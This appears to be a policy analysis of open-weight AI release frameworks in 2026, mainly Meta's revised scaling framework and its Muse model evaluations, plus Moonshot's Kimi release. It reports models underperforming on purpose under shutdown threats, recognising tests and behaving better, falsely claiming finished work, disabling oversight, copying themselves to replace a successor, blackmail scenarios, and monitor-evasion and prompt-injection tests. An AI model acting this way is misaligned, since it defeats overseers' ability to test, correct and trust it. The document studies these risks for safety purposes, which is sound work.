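Moonshot justified the release by arguing that it adds little marginal risk. Maier reports that the company doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that the release benefits defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review.

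A three-month rule would rarely have delayed an open release. Before K3.1 Pro came out, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute also warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Even after three months, releasing an open model with similar abilities gives attackers a version that nobody monitors.

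The comparison also rests on Moonshot's internal benchmark. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the predecessor, K3. NIST, the agency that houses the center, reported that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable of hacking as of June 2026. This suggests that Moonshot was starting from an already strong model, though it doesn't confirm the company's figures for K3.1 Pro.

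### No counterpart for misalignment

Moonshot reported no similar safeguard against misalignment. The only safety section Maier describes in the launch post is about cybersecurity. Moonshot did report that factual errors fell from 23.4% to 8.3% of the model's claims on a deliberately difficult internal test. This is useful to customers but, as with gpt-oss, factual error rates do not measure deception.

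Although Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, it increased the model's autonomy and promoted its ability to work by itself for long periods. In one internal project, K3.1 Pro developed a simulation of a walking human. Over 167 missions, the model analysed its own experiments and revised its methods until the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing almost at once. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links Moonshot's precautions to fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

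It would be difficult to prevent deception or escape attempts by removing training data in the same way. A company can find and delete exercises in exploiting the Linux kernel, but it has no comparable set of exercises that teach a model to try to escape. A model might learn to deceive because deception earned rewards on ordinary tasks.

Moonshot could still have copied the before-and-after comparison by testing K3 and K3.1 Pro for lying about unfinished work, evading monitors and ignoring an order to stop. If the extra reinforcement learning had made any of these more common, Moonshot could have changed the rewards or delayed releasing the weights.

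Outsiders have already run some such tests. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3, the predecessor, for misalignment, honesty and awareness of being evaluated, among other things. It compared K3 on Moonshot's servers, with reasoning on and a filter active, to the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no such filter. Testing the downloaded version is useful because it may behave differently from the hosted service. But reasoning and filtering both changed, so a difference between the two versions can't be attributed to either one alone. The audit is dated August 10, 2026, after the weights were published, so it could inform users but not Moonshot's decision to publish them.

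### Omission and absence

The table shows which of these developers had a public rule that could stop an open release because of autonomy or misalignment.

| Developer | Published framework | Risks covered | Could autonomy or misalignment stop an open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Misuse, manipulation and loss of control | Yes in principle, but the 2026 version gives no numerical limit |
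| Google (Gemma) | Yes, Google DeepMind's general framework | Misuse, automated AI research and deceptive reasoning | Possibly, mainly through tests of stronger models |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and discrimination | A committee could refuse a highly autonomous model, but there is no fixed limit |
| Moonshot | Not in METR's 2025 count | Cyberattacks, in the K3.1 Pro release | No public rule |
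| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not in METR's 2025 count | No public list | No public rule |

NVIDIA's framework is the closest to Meta's 2025 approach because it names catastrophic misuse and omits loss of control. Critics can ask NVIDIA to fix that omission. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks, so critics would first have to ask for one. These companies may test for more than they have disclosed, or for almost nothing.

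When these developers took a specific precaution before publishing weights, it was against misuse. Moonshot removed hacking material, Z.AI delayed a model because of cyber risk, and Google ran extra tests on Gemma 3 related to harmful substances. Only xAI set a numerical limit on a model's propensity to deceive, and within about a week it released a model that exceeded that limit.

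## Meta adds loss of control, April 2026

Meta added loss of control to its framework in version 2, dated April 7, 2026, fourteen months after version 1.1. The Center for AI Policy had found this kind of risk missing. Loss of control is now a third risk domain alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, with its own outcomes, scenarios and tests. The new version, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, ends with a log of the main changes. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement published on April 8, Meta says its standards apply to open releases, API access and closed models.

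The revision also allows a model that turns out to be dangerous to go ahead if Meta's safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta used to say that it would stop development or not release such a model.

### Scenarios without an attacker

In version 1.1, Meta looked for ways that threat actors could use a model, so its scenarios did not cover harms that nobody intended. Meta now defines threat modelling as identifying how frontier AI could contribute to specific outcomes, and it includes threat actors in a scenario only "as relevant". It can therefore write scenarios in which a model causes harm on its own, without anyone intending it.

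Meta also added propensities to the risk factors it looks for, since these scenarios have no criminal to supply the motive.

Meta keeps its four criteria for including a risk. In 2025, a self-copying model would have been hard to fit to these criteria, because it is difficult to trace how a few copies would lead to a disaster. Meta found that many routes to loss of control involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, the technical and organisational measures that let people direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It now avoids the tracing problem by treating the failure of such a mechanism as the outcome to prevent, without trying to list the disasters that might follow.

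In a footnote, Meta assumes that loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, because it thinks a system outside human control can't realistically be expected always to perform as intended. This assumption is sensible for planning, but Meta was unwilling to make a similar one in 2025, when it didn't want to spread its efforts across theoretical risks. Loss of control automatically meets the "net new" criterion, because Meta compares each outcome with what could happen without general-purpose AI, and in that case there would be no such system to lose control of.

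### Losing the ability to test and to monitor

One of Meta's two loss-of-control outcomes is that people can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This could happen if AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than a company can test them. It could also happen if a model consistently behaves differently in tests than in real use, for example because it recognises a test and hides what it can do.

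The other outcome is that people can no longer monitor a model while it is working. A model might disable or corrupt the monitoring software, or it might adjust its behaviour so that the software detects nothing wrong. Meta treats sabotage and evasion as separate scenarios because they require different abilities and safeguards.

With these outcomes Meta roughly caught up with the closed developers' 2025 thresholds for automated AI research and for evading oversight.

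### The two-stage test

Meta first gives a model fairly simple tasks to see whether it has the minimum abilities that a scenario requires. It calls these capability checkpoints and gives three examples:

- The model consistently completes software tasks, without help, that would take a professional familiar with such work two or more hours.
- In a test designed to bring this out, the model changes its performance on chosen benchmarks while performing normally on others.
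- The model carries out a main task and a competing side task together, without doing much worse at the main one.

If a model reaches none of the checkpoints, Meta rates its loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower and requires no specific safeguards. If it reaches any, it moves to a second stage of testing with harder, more realistic tasks. Two hours is a low threshold by 2026 standards, so it is a cautious trigger for further testing.

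In the second stage, Meta asks whether the model can do research typical of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta, or whether AI progress is accelerating well beyond its historical rate. As a sign of acceleration, Meta looks for models reaching the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release. This has to happen in several fields, such as mathematics and science, and for at least two of the latest benchmarks released in each field within 18 months. The measure depends on how hard the benchmarks are, so a run of very difficult ones could hide a real acceleration.

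A model meets Meta's standard for test recognition and monitoring if it can reliably avoid detection, or if Meta can't rule out that ability with reasonable confidence. Google DeepMind worded its thresholds similarly. This is a good rule for abilities that a model might conceal.

If Meta finds that a model could substantially contribute to a scenario, it does more threat modelling and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. It uses these to decide whether the model is high or critical risk.

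### Limits on lying and on harmful actions

Meta also measures propensities, and its framework gives two examples of acceptance limits. A model should score at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a benchmark the framework calls Agent Misalignment. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the first model released under the new rules, explains both tests and calls the second by its usual name, Agentic Misalignment.

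MASK, which xAI had used in its 2025 framework, measures whether a model's statements match its beliefs. Testers record the model's answers under neutral conditions, then pressure it to answer differently. Meta's score is the share of cases in which the model keeps to its belief. A model can be wrong and still count as honest, because the test compares its statements with its beliefs, not the facts.

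Under Meta's limit, a model could contradict its beliefs in up to 60% of cases and still pass. xAI had set its limit for lying at 50%. The objection to xAI's limit also applies to Meta's, because a model that lies under pressure from a prompt isn't necessarily pursuing its own goals.

Agentic Misalignment comes closer to that danger. The model plays an agent that oversees email at a simulated company and has access to sensitive information. It then learns that the company's plans conflict with its assigned goal, or that the company intends to replace it or restrict its autonomy. The 234 test cases give the model opportunities to commit blackmail or corporate espionage, or to take actions that would kill someone. Meta counts the cases in which the model recognises that an action is harmful and takes it anyway.

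The scenarios leave the model no ethical way to protect its goal, so it must either accept failure or do harm. The score therefore doesn't predict how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary work. Even so, 50% is a generous limit, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions when Meta ran the benchmark.

Meta calls both limits illustrative and says it may revise them. They apply once a model reaches certain checkpoints, such as the two-hour software tasks or completing a hidden malicious task alongside the user's. The results are only one part of Meta's overall assessment. The limits might never apply to a model that lies constantly but is bad at programming and concealment, a weakness OpenAI's 2025 rules shared. But Meta published numbers for propensity, which the closed developers had not done in their 2025 policies.

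### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta kept its three risk thresholds but changed the action attached to each:

| Threshold | Version 1.1, 2025 | Version 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta also changed the main standard for reaching the upper thresholds from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a material factor in the outcome. Several models can meet this standard at once, so a dangerous model can still meet it after someone else has published an equally capable one.

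Meta still uses "uniquely enable" as one criterion for critical risk. A model is critical if its deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, or if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario. The second criterion suits loss of control because a model could interfere with its own evaluation before anyone outside the company has used it.

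Versions 1.1 and 2 of Meta's framework have similar requirements for releasing high-risk models. Version 1.1 required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate before release, and version 2 requires it to define, implement and validate safeguards that bring the risk to moderate or lower. The main difference is that a high rating now describes the model before safeguards, so a model can keep that rating when Meta releases it.

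The change at the critical threshold is more serious. Meta's table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The accompanying text is stricter and requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also describes the security needed for a critical model as "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to develop with mitigations. Version 1.1 required development to halt at this threshold, although the halt could be temporary.

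Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk threshold, and either of them can approve deployment after a review of the remaining risk. The board provides oversight, but the framework doesn't require an outside body to agree.

In return, Meta promises to publish much more than it did for Llama 4, for which it published no risk rating. Each frontier release will come with a preparedness report containing test results, safeguards and the reasons for the release decision. Meta must also report undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged, such as reward hacking or scheming, and any evidence that training has obscured the model's reasoning. A separate model specification will describe how Meta intends its models to behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and Meta will publish tests of how well they conform. Employees can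 report breaches of the framework anonymously.

### How the new rules fit open weights

Version 2 allows Meta to publish weights, so it matters how well the rules suit a model that anyone can download. The rules now cover more models. Meta treats a model as frontier if it is likely to be more capable in a risk domain than Meta's existing models, if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, or if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 computing operations. Unlike NVIDIA's definition, this one probably covers a developer that always stays slightly behind the leaders.

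For a closed model, Meta's testers imagine an attacker who has API access and tries to get around refusals, but for an open release they imagine one who can train the model further. Meta promises that before publishing any weights, it will give the model extra training in the relevant domain to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. This resembles OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Because the promise appears in the general part of the framework, it should apply to all three domains.

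Only the cybersecurity section specifies how testing depends on the type of release. For internal use, Meta tests the base model. For apps and ordinary API access it adds software tools, and for open weights it adds fine-tuning as well. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates it moderate risk or lower. Otherwise Meta treats it as high risk until harder tests are complete.

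The loss-of-control section has no test specific to open weights. This may be because Meta says the risk is about equally likely with any type of deployment. Testers could still follow the general promise by training a copy to recognise evaluations or conceal a side task, then repeating both stages. But the limits for MASK and Agentic Misalignment apply to the model as Meta trained it, and Meta doesn't require testers to check how easily further training would change the scores.

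A more basic problem is that once a model's weights are public, many copies will run without a monitor. Meta tests whether a model could evade or disable a monitor, but a model that is bad at concealment could pass every such test and then run unmonitored on a private machine. Most of the safeguards Meta plans for loss of control, such as better detection systems, also depend on someone running them. Keeping a model's reasoning easy to monitor would still help users who want to supervise it.

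"Deploy with mitigations" has a similar weakness for misuse. Meta's example of an acceptable biological safeguard requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous requests, and 40% of the time when testers use a range of attacks. Anyone who downloads the weights can train those refusals away. Under its more demanding threat model for open weights, Meta should reject such a safeguard, but it would then have few others that could bring a model from high risk down to moderate.

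### Replication stays on a watch list

Meta lists two other failures of control as emerging risks and sets no thresholds for them because it considers the available tests too immature. One would happen gradually, as people came to rely on AI so heavily that they could no longer understand, review or override its decisions. The other is a failure of containment, in which a model might copy its own weights out of the company, which Meta calls self-exfiltration, or acquire money and computers and replicate itself.

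Self-exfiltration matters little for a model whose weights are already public. Replication still matters, because a model that can find paid work and rent servers could do so from any downloaded copy. Meta had no category for replication in 2025. It now treats replication roughly as OpenAI did a year earlier, as a subject for research that cannot by itself stop a release.

The same list includes physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones. It also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, for which Meta thinks access to materials is a bigger obstacle than access to expert knowledge.

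### Muse Spark's results

Meta released Muse Spark, the model that runs its Meta AI assistant, with closed weights. Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and judged that refusals and user monitoring reduced this risk to moderate or lower. It rated the cybersecurity and loss of control risks moderate or lower even before safeguards.

To test whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research, Meta gave it a set of hard software problems that take a person more than an hour. Meta's framework had set the length at two hours. Because shorter tasks are easier, the change made the checkpoint easier to reach. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of the problems, below Meta's threshold of about 50%.

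The model was further from the threshold on machine-learning work. In 30 data-science competitions, it did well enough to win a medal 15.8% of the time, compared with a threshold of 60%. It had 24 hours for each task but submitted after about four hours on average. On 20 research problems, it beat the best published human results on five, though not reliably.

Meta also told Muse Spark to do badly on chemistry and biology questions while answering general-knowledge questions normally. Its scores fell by about 32 percentage points on chemistry and biology and by less than one point on general knowledge. This meets a literal reading of the framework's checkpoint for selective performance. Meta then examined whether the model could hide what it was doing, and found that a simple monitor reading its reasoning caught more than 90% of the cases.

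Meta then removed the instruction to underperform but warned the model that appearing too capable could lead to restrictions or a shutdown. Average scores fell by two to four points, with significant drops on two of the six question sets. Meta calls this "emerging evidence" of self-directed underperformance. The effect was small, but it occurred in the domain where a misleadingly low score would be most dangerous.

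To test monitoring, Meta gave the model an ordinary task and a hidden one and checked whether it could complete both unnoticed. It succeeded 36.2% of the time without a monitor, 8.8% with one, and less than 2% when the monitor could also read the model's reasoning. Meta's threshold for concern was 60%, so a model could become much better at concealment before its rating changed.

Muse Spark scored 89.1% on MASK, far above the minimum. On Agentic Misalignment, it took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, just under the 50% limit, with a margin of error extending to 52.5%. Meta called the result acceptable and noted that Meta AI did not use the model as an autonomous agent. The limit may not have applied, because Muse Spark had reached neither of the two checkpoints that Meta gives as examples of when it does.

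The result was therefore a poor test of whether Meta would withhold a model because of its propensities. Even if the model had scored 55%, which is above the published limit, Meta could have argued that it was not capable enough for the limit to matter.

### Apollo Research and evaluation awareness

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also examined Muse Spark. Meta reports that Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often described a scenario as an alignment test, sometimes mentioned Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was being tested.

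This weakens the evidence from every propensity test, including the ones with reassuring results.

Meta then searched Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and found them in 17.6% of samples from public benchmarks and 1.0% from internal ones. The difference may be because the training data included material about the public tests, or because the internal scenarios were more realistic. On the chemical and biological tests, the rate never exceeded 2.1%, so those capability scores are probably less affected.

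Meta then compared Muse Spark's behaviour when it suspected a test with its behaviour when it did not. The results differed significantly on three evaluations, and the model did better on all three when it suspected a test. For example, it correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time otherwise. Meta gives the total number of evaluations compared as 20 in its summary but 10 in its detailed results.

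Meta finds only limited evidence that awareness changed behaviour. It acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and that something else could explain both the suspicion and the better behaviour. Its published comparison leaves out MASK and Agentic Misalignment, the two benchmarks with acceptance limits. The findings are a reason to put less weight on the 89.1%, but they don't show that the model was only pretending to be honest.

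Apollo also found that Muse Spark acted covertly in 8% of cases on average when nothing strongly encouraged it to. It falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks up to 30% of the time. When given strong incentives to pursue a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes, it tried to disable oversight at what Meta calls "significant rates", and in a separate test it often copied itself to another server and replaced its intended successor.

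Meta gives these last scenarios limited weight as evidence about real use because Apollo designed them to provoke such behaviour and they lacked realistic monitoring and security. The copying result also did not count directly towards the loss-of-control rating, because self-exfiltration is on the list of emerging risks.

### Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated June 3, covers a version of Muse Spark that uses several agents and more reasoning to answer difficult questions. This version was available only in a chat window, so Meta did not repeat the tests that involve software tools. For loss of control, Meta ran MASK and a test of deliberate underperformance.

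The results of the underperformance test were hard to interpret. Under threats of shutdown, the model refused 21% to 56% of the questions, compared with about 2% or less in normal conditions. Its reasoning suggested that it was treating the prompts as an attempt to trick it into giving dangerous help. Meta acknowledges that it could not fully distinguish ordinary safety refusals from attempts to hide ability. It had reduced this problem for Muse Spark by testing a version without refusal training, but it tested Contemplating only in the form users would encounter.

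On July 9, Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available to outside developers through an API that let them connect the model to software tools. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the new model solved 24 of the 42 hard software problems at least once, which took it past the 50% threshold and triggered further evaluation. The framework requires the model to succeed consistently, so counting a problem after a single success made the threshold easier to reach.

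Meta then compared the model with competitors on longer coding and research tasks. The model usually trailed the best of them, and although it beat expert results on seven of the 20 research problems, its performance was inconsistent. Meta concluded that the model could not reliably sustain AI research and kept the rating at moderate or lower. Meta followed its two-stage process as written, but it published no second-stage score that would have changed the result.

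| Test | Meta's threshold or limit | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved | About 50% triggers more tests | 42.9% | Not repeated | 57% |
| Visible and hidden tasks both completed while a monitor read the model's reasoning | 60% | Below 2% | Not repeated | 6.8% |
| MASK honesty score | At least 40% | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | At most 50% | 47.7% | Not repeated | 1.1% |
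| Loss-of-control rating | | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark 1.1 was somewhat better at completing a hidden task under monitoring but remained far below the threshold. It also thought more often about the consequences of a test. Under the strongest threats of shutdown, a version without refusal training showed strategic reasoning in 30.1% of samples, about twice the rate Meta found for the first model. Its scores barely fell, so it seems to have considered underperforming much more often than it actually underperformed.

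Harmful actions fell from 47.7% to 1.1% when Meta first offered the model for use as an agent. But Muse Spark 1.1 voiced awareness of the test in about 79% of the Agentic Misalignment runs, and Meta reports significant differences between runs with and without this awareness. Meta puts the harm rate in the aware runs at only about 4%, but even that is too high to fit an overall rate of 1.1%. Better training could explain much of the apparent improvement, but the model may also have learned to recognise a well-known test.

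None of the three models had open weights. In the reports on Muse Spark and Contemplating, Meta says it left out malicious fine-tuning because users could not access the weights. The ratings in those reports therefore do not automatically apply to a downloadable version, and the framework requires Meta to update a model's report if it moves the model from closed deployment to open release.

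## Meta's open releases under the revised framework, August to December 2026

In the months after it revised its framework, Meta published the weights of two models, Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and Muse Spark Open on October 15. Nothing Meta said about either release suggests that the new loss-of-control criterion came close to preventing it.

Meta had kept its new Muse models closed until the August release. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta also promised to publish a version of the stronger Muse Spark "in the coming weeks". It did so about two months later.

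### Muse Glimmer: outside the definition of frontier AI

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs AI agents on a person's own computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Meta compressed the language model to under 20 GB, small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card, and designed Muse Glimmer to work without a network connection. People can therefore run it where neither Meta nor a hosting company can monitor it.

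In the model card included with Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, a copy of the model on Hugging Face, Meta says Glimmer falls outside its definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed the risks anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated the risk moderate or lower in all three domains. It tested Glimmer directly for chemical and biological risk but inferred the cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0.

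Under this definition, Meta could reasonably say that its promises to produce a preparedness report and to run fine-tuning tests before an open release did not cover Glimmer. The card doesn't mention any test of a fine-tuned copy, although Meta published the full-precision weights partly so that people could fine-tune them.

Glimmer was below Meta's frontier but still very capable. It solved 76.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, about four points more than NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, though the gap may mean little because developers run this benchmark with different tools.

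Under Meta's definition, a future model as advanced as Muse Spark should still count as frontier, no matter how far ahead Meta's best model is by then, because Meta had found Muse Spark dangerous without safeguards.

### Why weapons got a direct test

Meta could not have inferred a moderate rating for chemical and biological weapons in the same way. Muse Spark's rating in that domain depended on refusals and user monitoring, and Meta can't rely on either once people download the weights.

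Meta therefore ran six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It compared Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size and with Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. These are four of the results:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in laboratory procedures) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| VCT (practical virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
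| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six benchmarks and was roughly level with models of its size. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats upon release".

This is a marginal-risk argument, much like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. It is persuasive about Glimmer alone. But on ProtocolQA, a model that fits on a home computer came within two points of Kimi K3, so people who couldn't run Kimi K3 gained access to a model nearly as good at finding laboratory mistakes. Comparing models only by their scores doesn't account for that change in who can use them.

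Besides the comparison, Meta ran its own tests of the obstacles that would normally stop a real attacker, and these produced a rating of moderate or lower. The tests are better evidence about absolute risk than the comparison, although an attacker with a retrained copy might get better results than the released model did.

### Testing the loss-of-control inference

Muse Spark 1.0 had been rated moderate or lower in the other two domains. Meta argued briefly that Glimmer should be rated no higher because it is "broadly weaker".

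An obvious objection is that the original rating was for a model deployed differently. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assessed a model that ran Meta's own assistant on servers where Meta could monitor it, change it or turn it off, whereas users can run Glimmer wherever they like.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because Meta had rated Muse Spark's loss-of-control risk before counting any safeguards. Even without a monitor, Muse Spark had stayed well below Meta's threshold for completing hidden tasks. If Glimmer is less capable at the relevant skills, removing the monitor doesn't by itself push it over that threshold. A model weaker than Muse Spark also seems unlikely to speed up AI research so much that Meta could no longer keep up with testing.

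The inference is much less reliable for propensities. A weaker model isn't necessarily more honest or more willing to accept being replaced. Muse Spark had only just stayed within the Agentic Misalignment limit, and when Meta accepted that result, it noted that Meta AI did not use the model as an autonomous agent. Glimmer is designed to be an autonomous agent, so even if it behaved exactly like Muse Spark, Meta would have needed a new reason to accept the result.

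Glimmer might not behave like Muse Spark at all. Distillation could have passed on the larger model's behaviors, and later safety training could have improved them or introduced new ones. The card contains no Glimmer score for Agentic Misalignment or MASK, though both should take little compute to run on a model this small. Even so, Glimmer might have been too weak to trigger Meta's limits.

Another weakness of the inference is that Meta had not maliciously fine-tuned Muse Spark, so the inherited cyber rating comes from an easier test than Meta would require of a frontier model with open weights.

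OpenAI's training on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss, whereas Moonshot's much broader post-training made Kimi K3 far better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot had far more resources than most people who will fine-tune Glimmer, and Kimi K3 is much larger than Glimmer, so an ordinary attacker's gains from fine-tuning would probably be closer to OpenAI's. Meta's cyber rating is therefore likely right, but a fine-tuning experiment would have been better evidence than a comparison with a closed model.

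### Agents that other people can hijack

Meta did evaluate Glimmer for more everyday kinds of unwanted behaviour, under "agentic risk", one of its four evaluation areas. Its policies for this area require the model to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, stay within the limits of the software that runs it, and resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent will follow them. Meta trained the model with examples of correct behaviour and penalties for breaking the policies.

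The published results are mixed:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt-injection attacks (Siren AgentDojo) | 28.4% | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| Privacy violations (CI Memories) | 26.4% | 12.1% | 53.4% |

It is risky to leave an agent alone with someone's email if strangers can hijack it in more than a quarter of test attacks. This is mainly a misuse problem, because a hijacked agent is doing what an attacker wants. The test doesn't measure whether Glimmer would conceal a failure or resist shutdown when no attacker is involved.

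Meta reports no release limit for either score. It advises developers to add their own guardrails, such as having a person confirm irreversible actions, and not to deploy the model without a wider system of protections. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the most useful precautions to the developers who deploy the model.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open was a much bigger step, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta built it for coding and long, multi-step tasks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, so it came after both closed versions whose loss-of-control tests Meta had reported in detail.

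The model's size makes private use more expensive but does not prevent it. The model will mostly run in data centres, where the hosting companies could monitor their customers. But Meta also shows how to run it on two Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory each, and Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* offers converted copies that people can run on their own machines.

Meta's published case for the release is brief. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own considerations. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also says that Meta evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the thresholds for release.

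The announcement doesn't name those risks, give a rating for any of them, or mention tests of retrained copies. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". Searches on December 6, 2026, more than seven weeks after the release, did not find that report, though Meta may have published it.

Meta judged Glimmer against its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in August, but judged Muse Spark Open against the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework in October. In the October announcement, Meta didn't explain what it had changed apart from the name, or whether the loss-of-control thresholds had stayed the same. Meeting "the thresholds" in October may therefore not mean passing the tests Meta described in April.

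### The harder problem was probably biology

Muse Spark 1.0 needed safeguards to qualify for release in the chemical and biological domain. Version 1.2 probably started from a similar level of risk, unless Meta removed some of the relevant knowledge. Meta could no longer reduce that risk by monitoring users, so it would have to rely on the model's refusals, including whatever the extra safety training added.

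Attackers can remove a model's refusals by retraining it. PyTorch supported both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of Muse Spark Open from the day of its release, and Meta encourages developers to customise the model with these tools. Customisation is legitimate and one of the main benefits of open weights, but because of it, useful evidence would compare how much dangerous help the model gives as released with how much it gives after a competent team has spent a few weeks retraining it.

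Meta may have had another justification for the release. It might have decided that existing open models already offered similar help, as it did for Glimmer, or the new framework might set different thresholds. The first argument depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, and the second on how much risk Meta will accept.

Loss of control was probably the easier criterion to meet. Muse Spark 1.1 had scored well within both of Meta's propensity limits, and its loss-of-control rating had stayed at moderate or lower. If version 1.2 behaved similarly, Meta would have had little reason under its April rules to withhold the weights.

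That would still be fairly weak evidence about behaviour after release. Version 1.1 had usually recognised the Agentic Misalignment test as a test, and the scores apply only to the version Meta trained. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing jobs by any means might unintentionally make it less honest. Meta could test for this by retraining a copy on ordinary commercial tasks and repeating MASK. Such retraining would be closer to how most people will modify the model than training it to build weapons.

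### Muse Wonder and the reasons for staying closed

Shortly before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, and kept its weights closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, explained that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Bloomberg, as cited in Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

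Neither reason identifies a risk domain. "Security" might refer to hacking, biological weapons, theft by competitors, national security or even loss of control, though the last isn't the most natural reading. "Performance" sounds more like a commercial or technical reason than a safety one. Wang's explanation therefore gives no basis for saying that the loss-of-control criterion kept Muse Wonder closed.

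Misuse risk alone could have been enough reason for Meta to withhold Muse Wonder's weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored the model's strongest setting as equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI had already treated its earlier GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. If Muse Wonder has similar abilities, Meta would struggle to find safeguards for those domains that still worked after someone retrained the weights. It could then refuse to release them without deciding whether loss of control was a further reason.

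Wang's statement also describes a different kind of rule from the framework's. A framework is supposed to keep a model closed if it is too dangerous, while a policy of not opening the most advanced technology keeps Meta's best model closed. The two rules often lead to the same decision, since the best model is usually the most dangerous. But once Meta has a better model, the policy no longer covers the older one, which is just as capable as before.

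The order of Meta's releases fits the second kind of rule. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Six weeks later it published the weights of version 1.2 instead. By then Meta had both a newer version of Muse Spark and the stronger Muse Wonder.

Keeping open releases a version behind the hosted model has a safety benefit, which may be larger for misalignment than for misuse. While a model is available only as a hosted service, its developer can watch how it behaves in real work and find problems that tests missed. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery only after release, when it could still restore the older version. A few months of hosted use would give Meta a chance to catch such faults before copies spread, provided it looked for them and was prepared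 to cancel the open release. Waiting does much less to prevent a model from helping with weapons, because the model will still have that ability when its weights are released.

### Strategy and law

Wang also gave reasons for publishing that had little to do with risk ratings. Kitson reports that Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in the United States. Wang expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considered that a good outcome. So if "security" meant keeping technology away from foreign rivals, the concern apparently applied to Muse Wonder but not to Muse Spark Open, one step below it.

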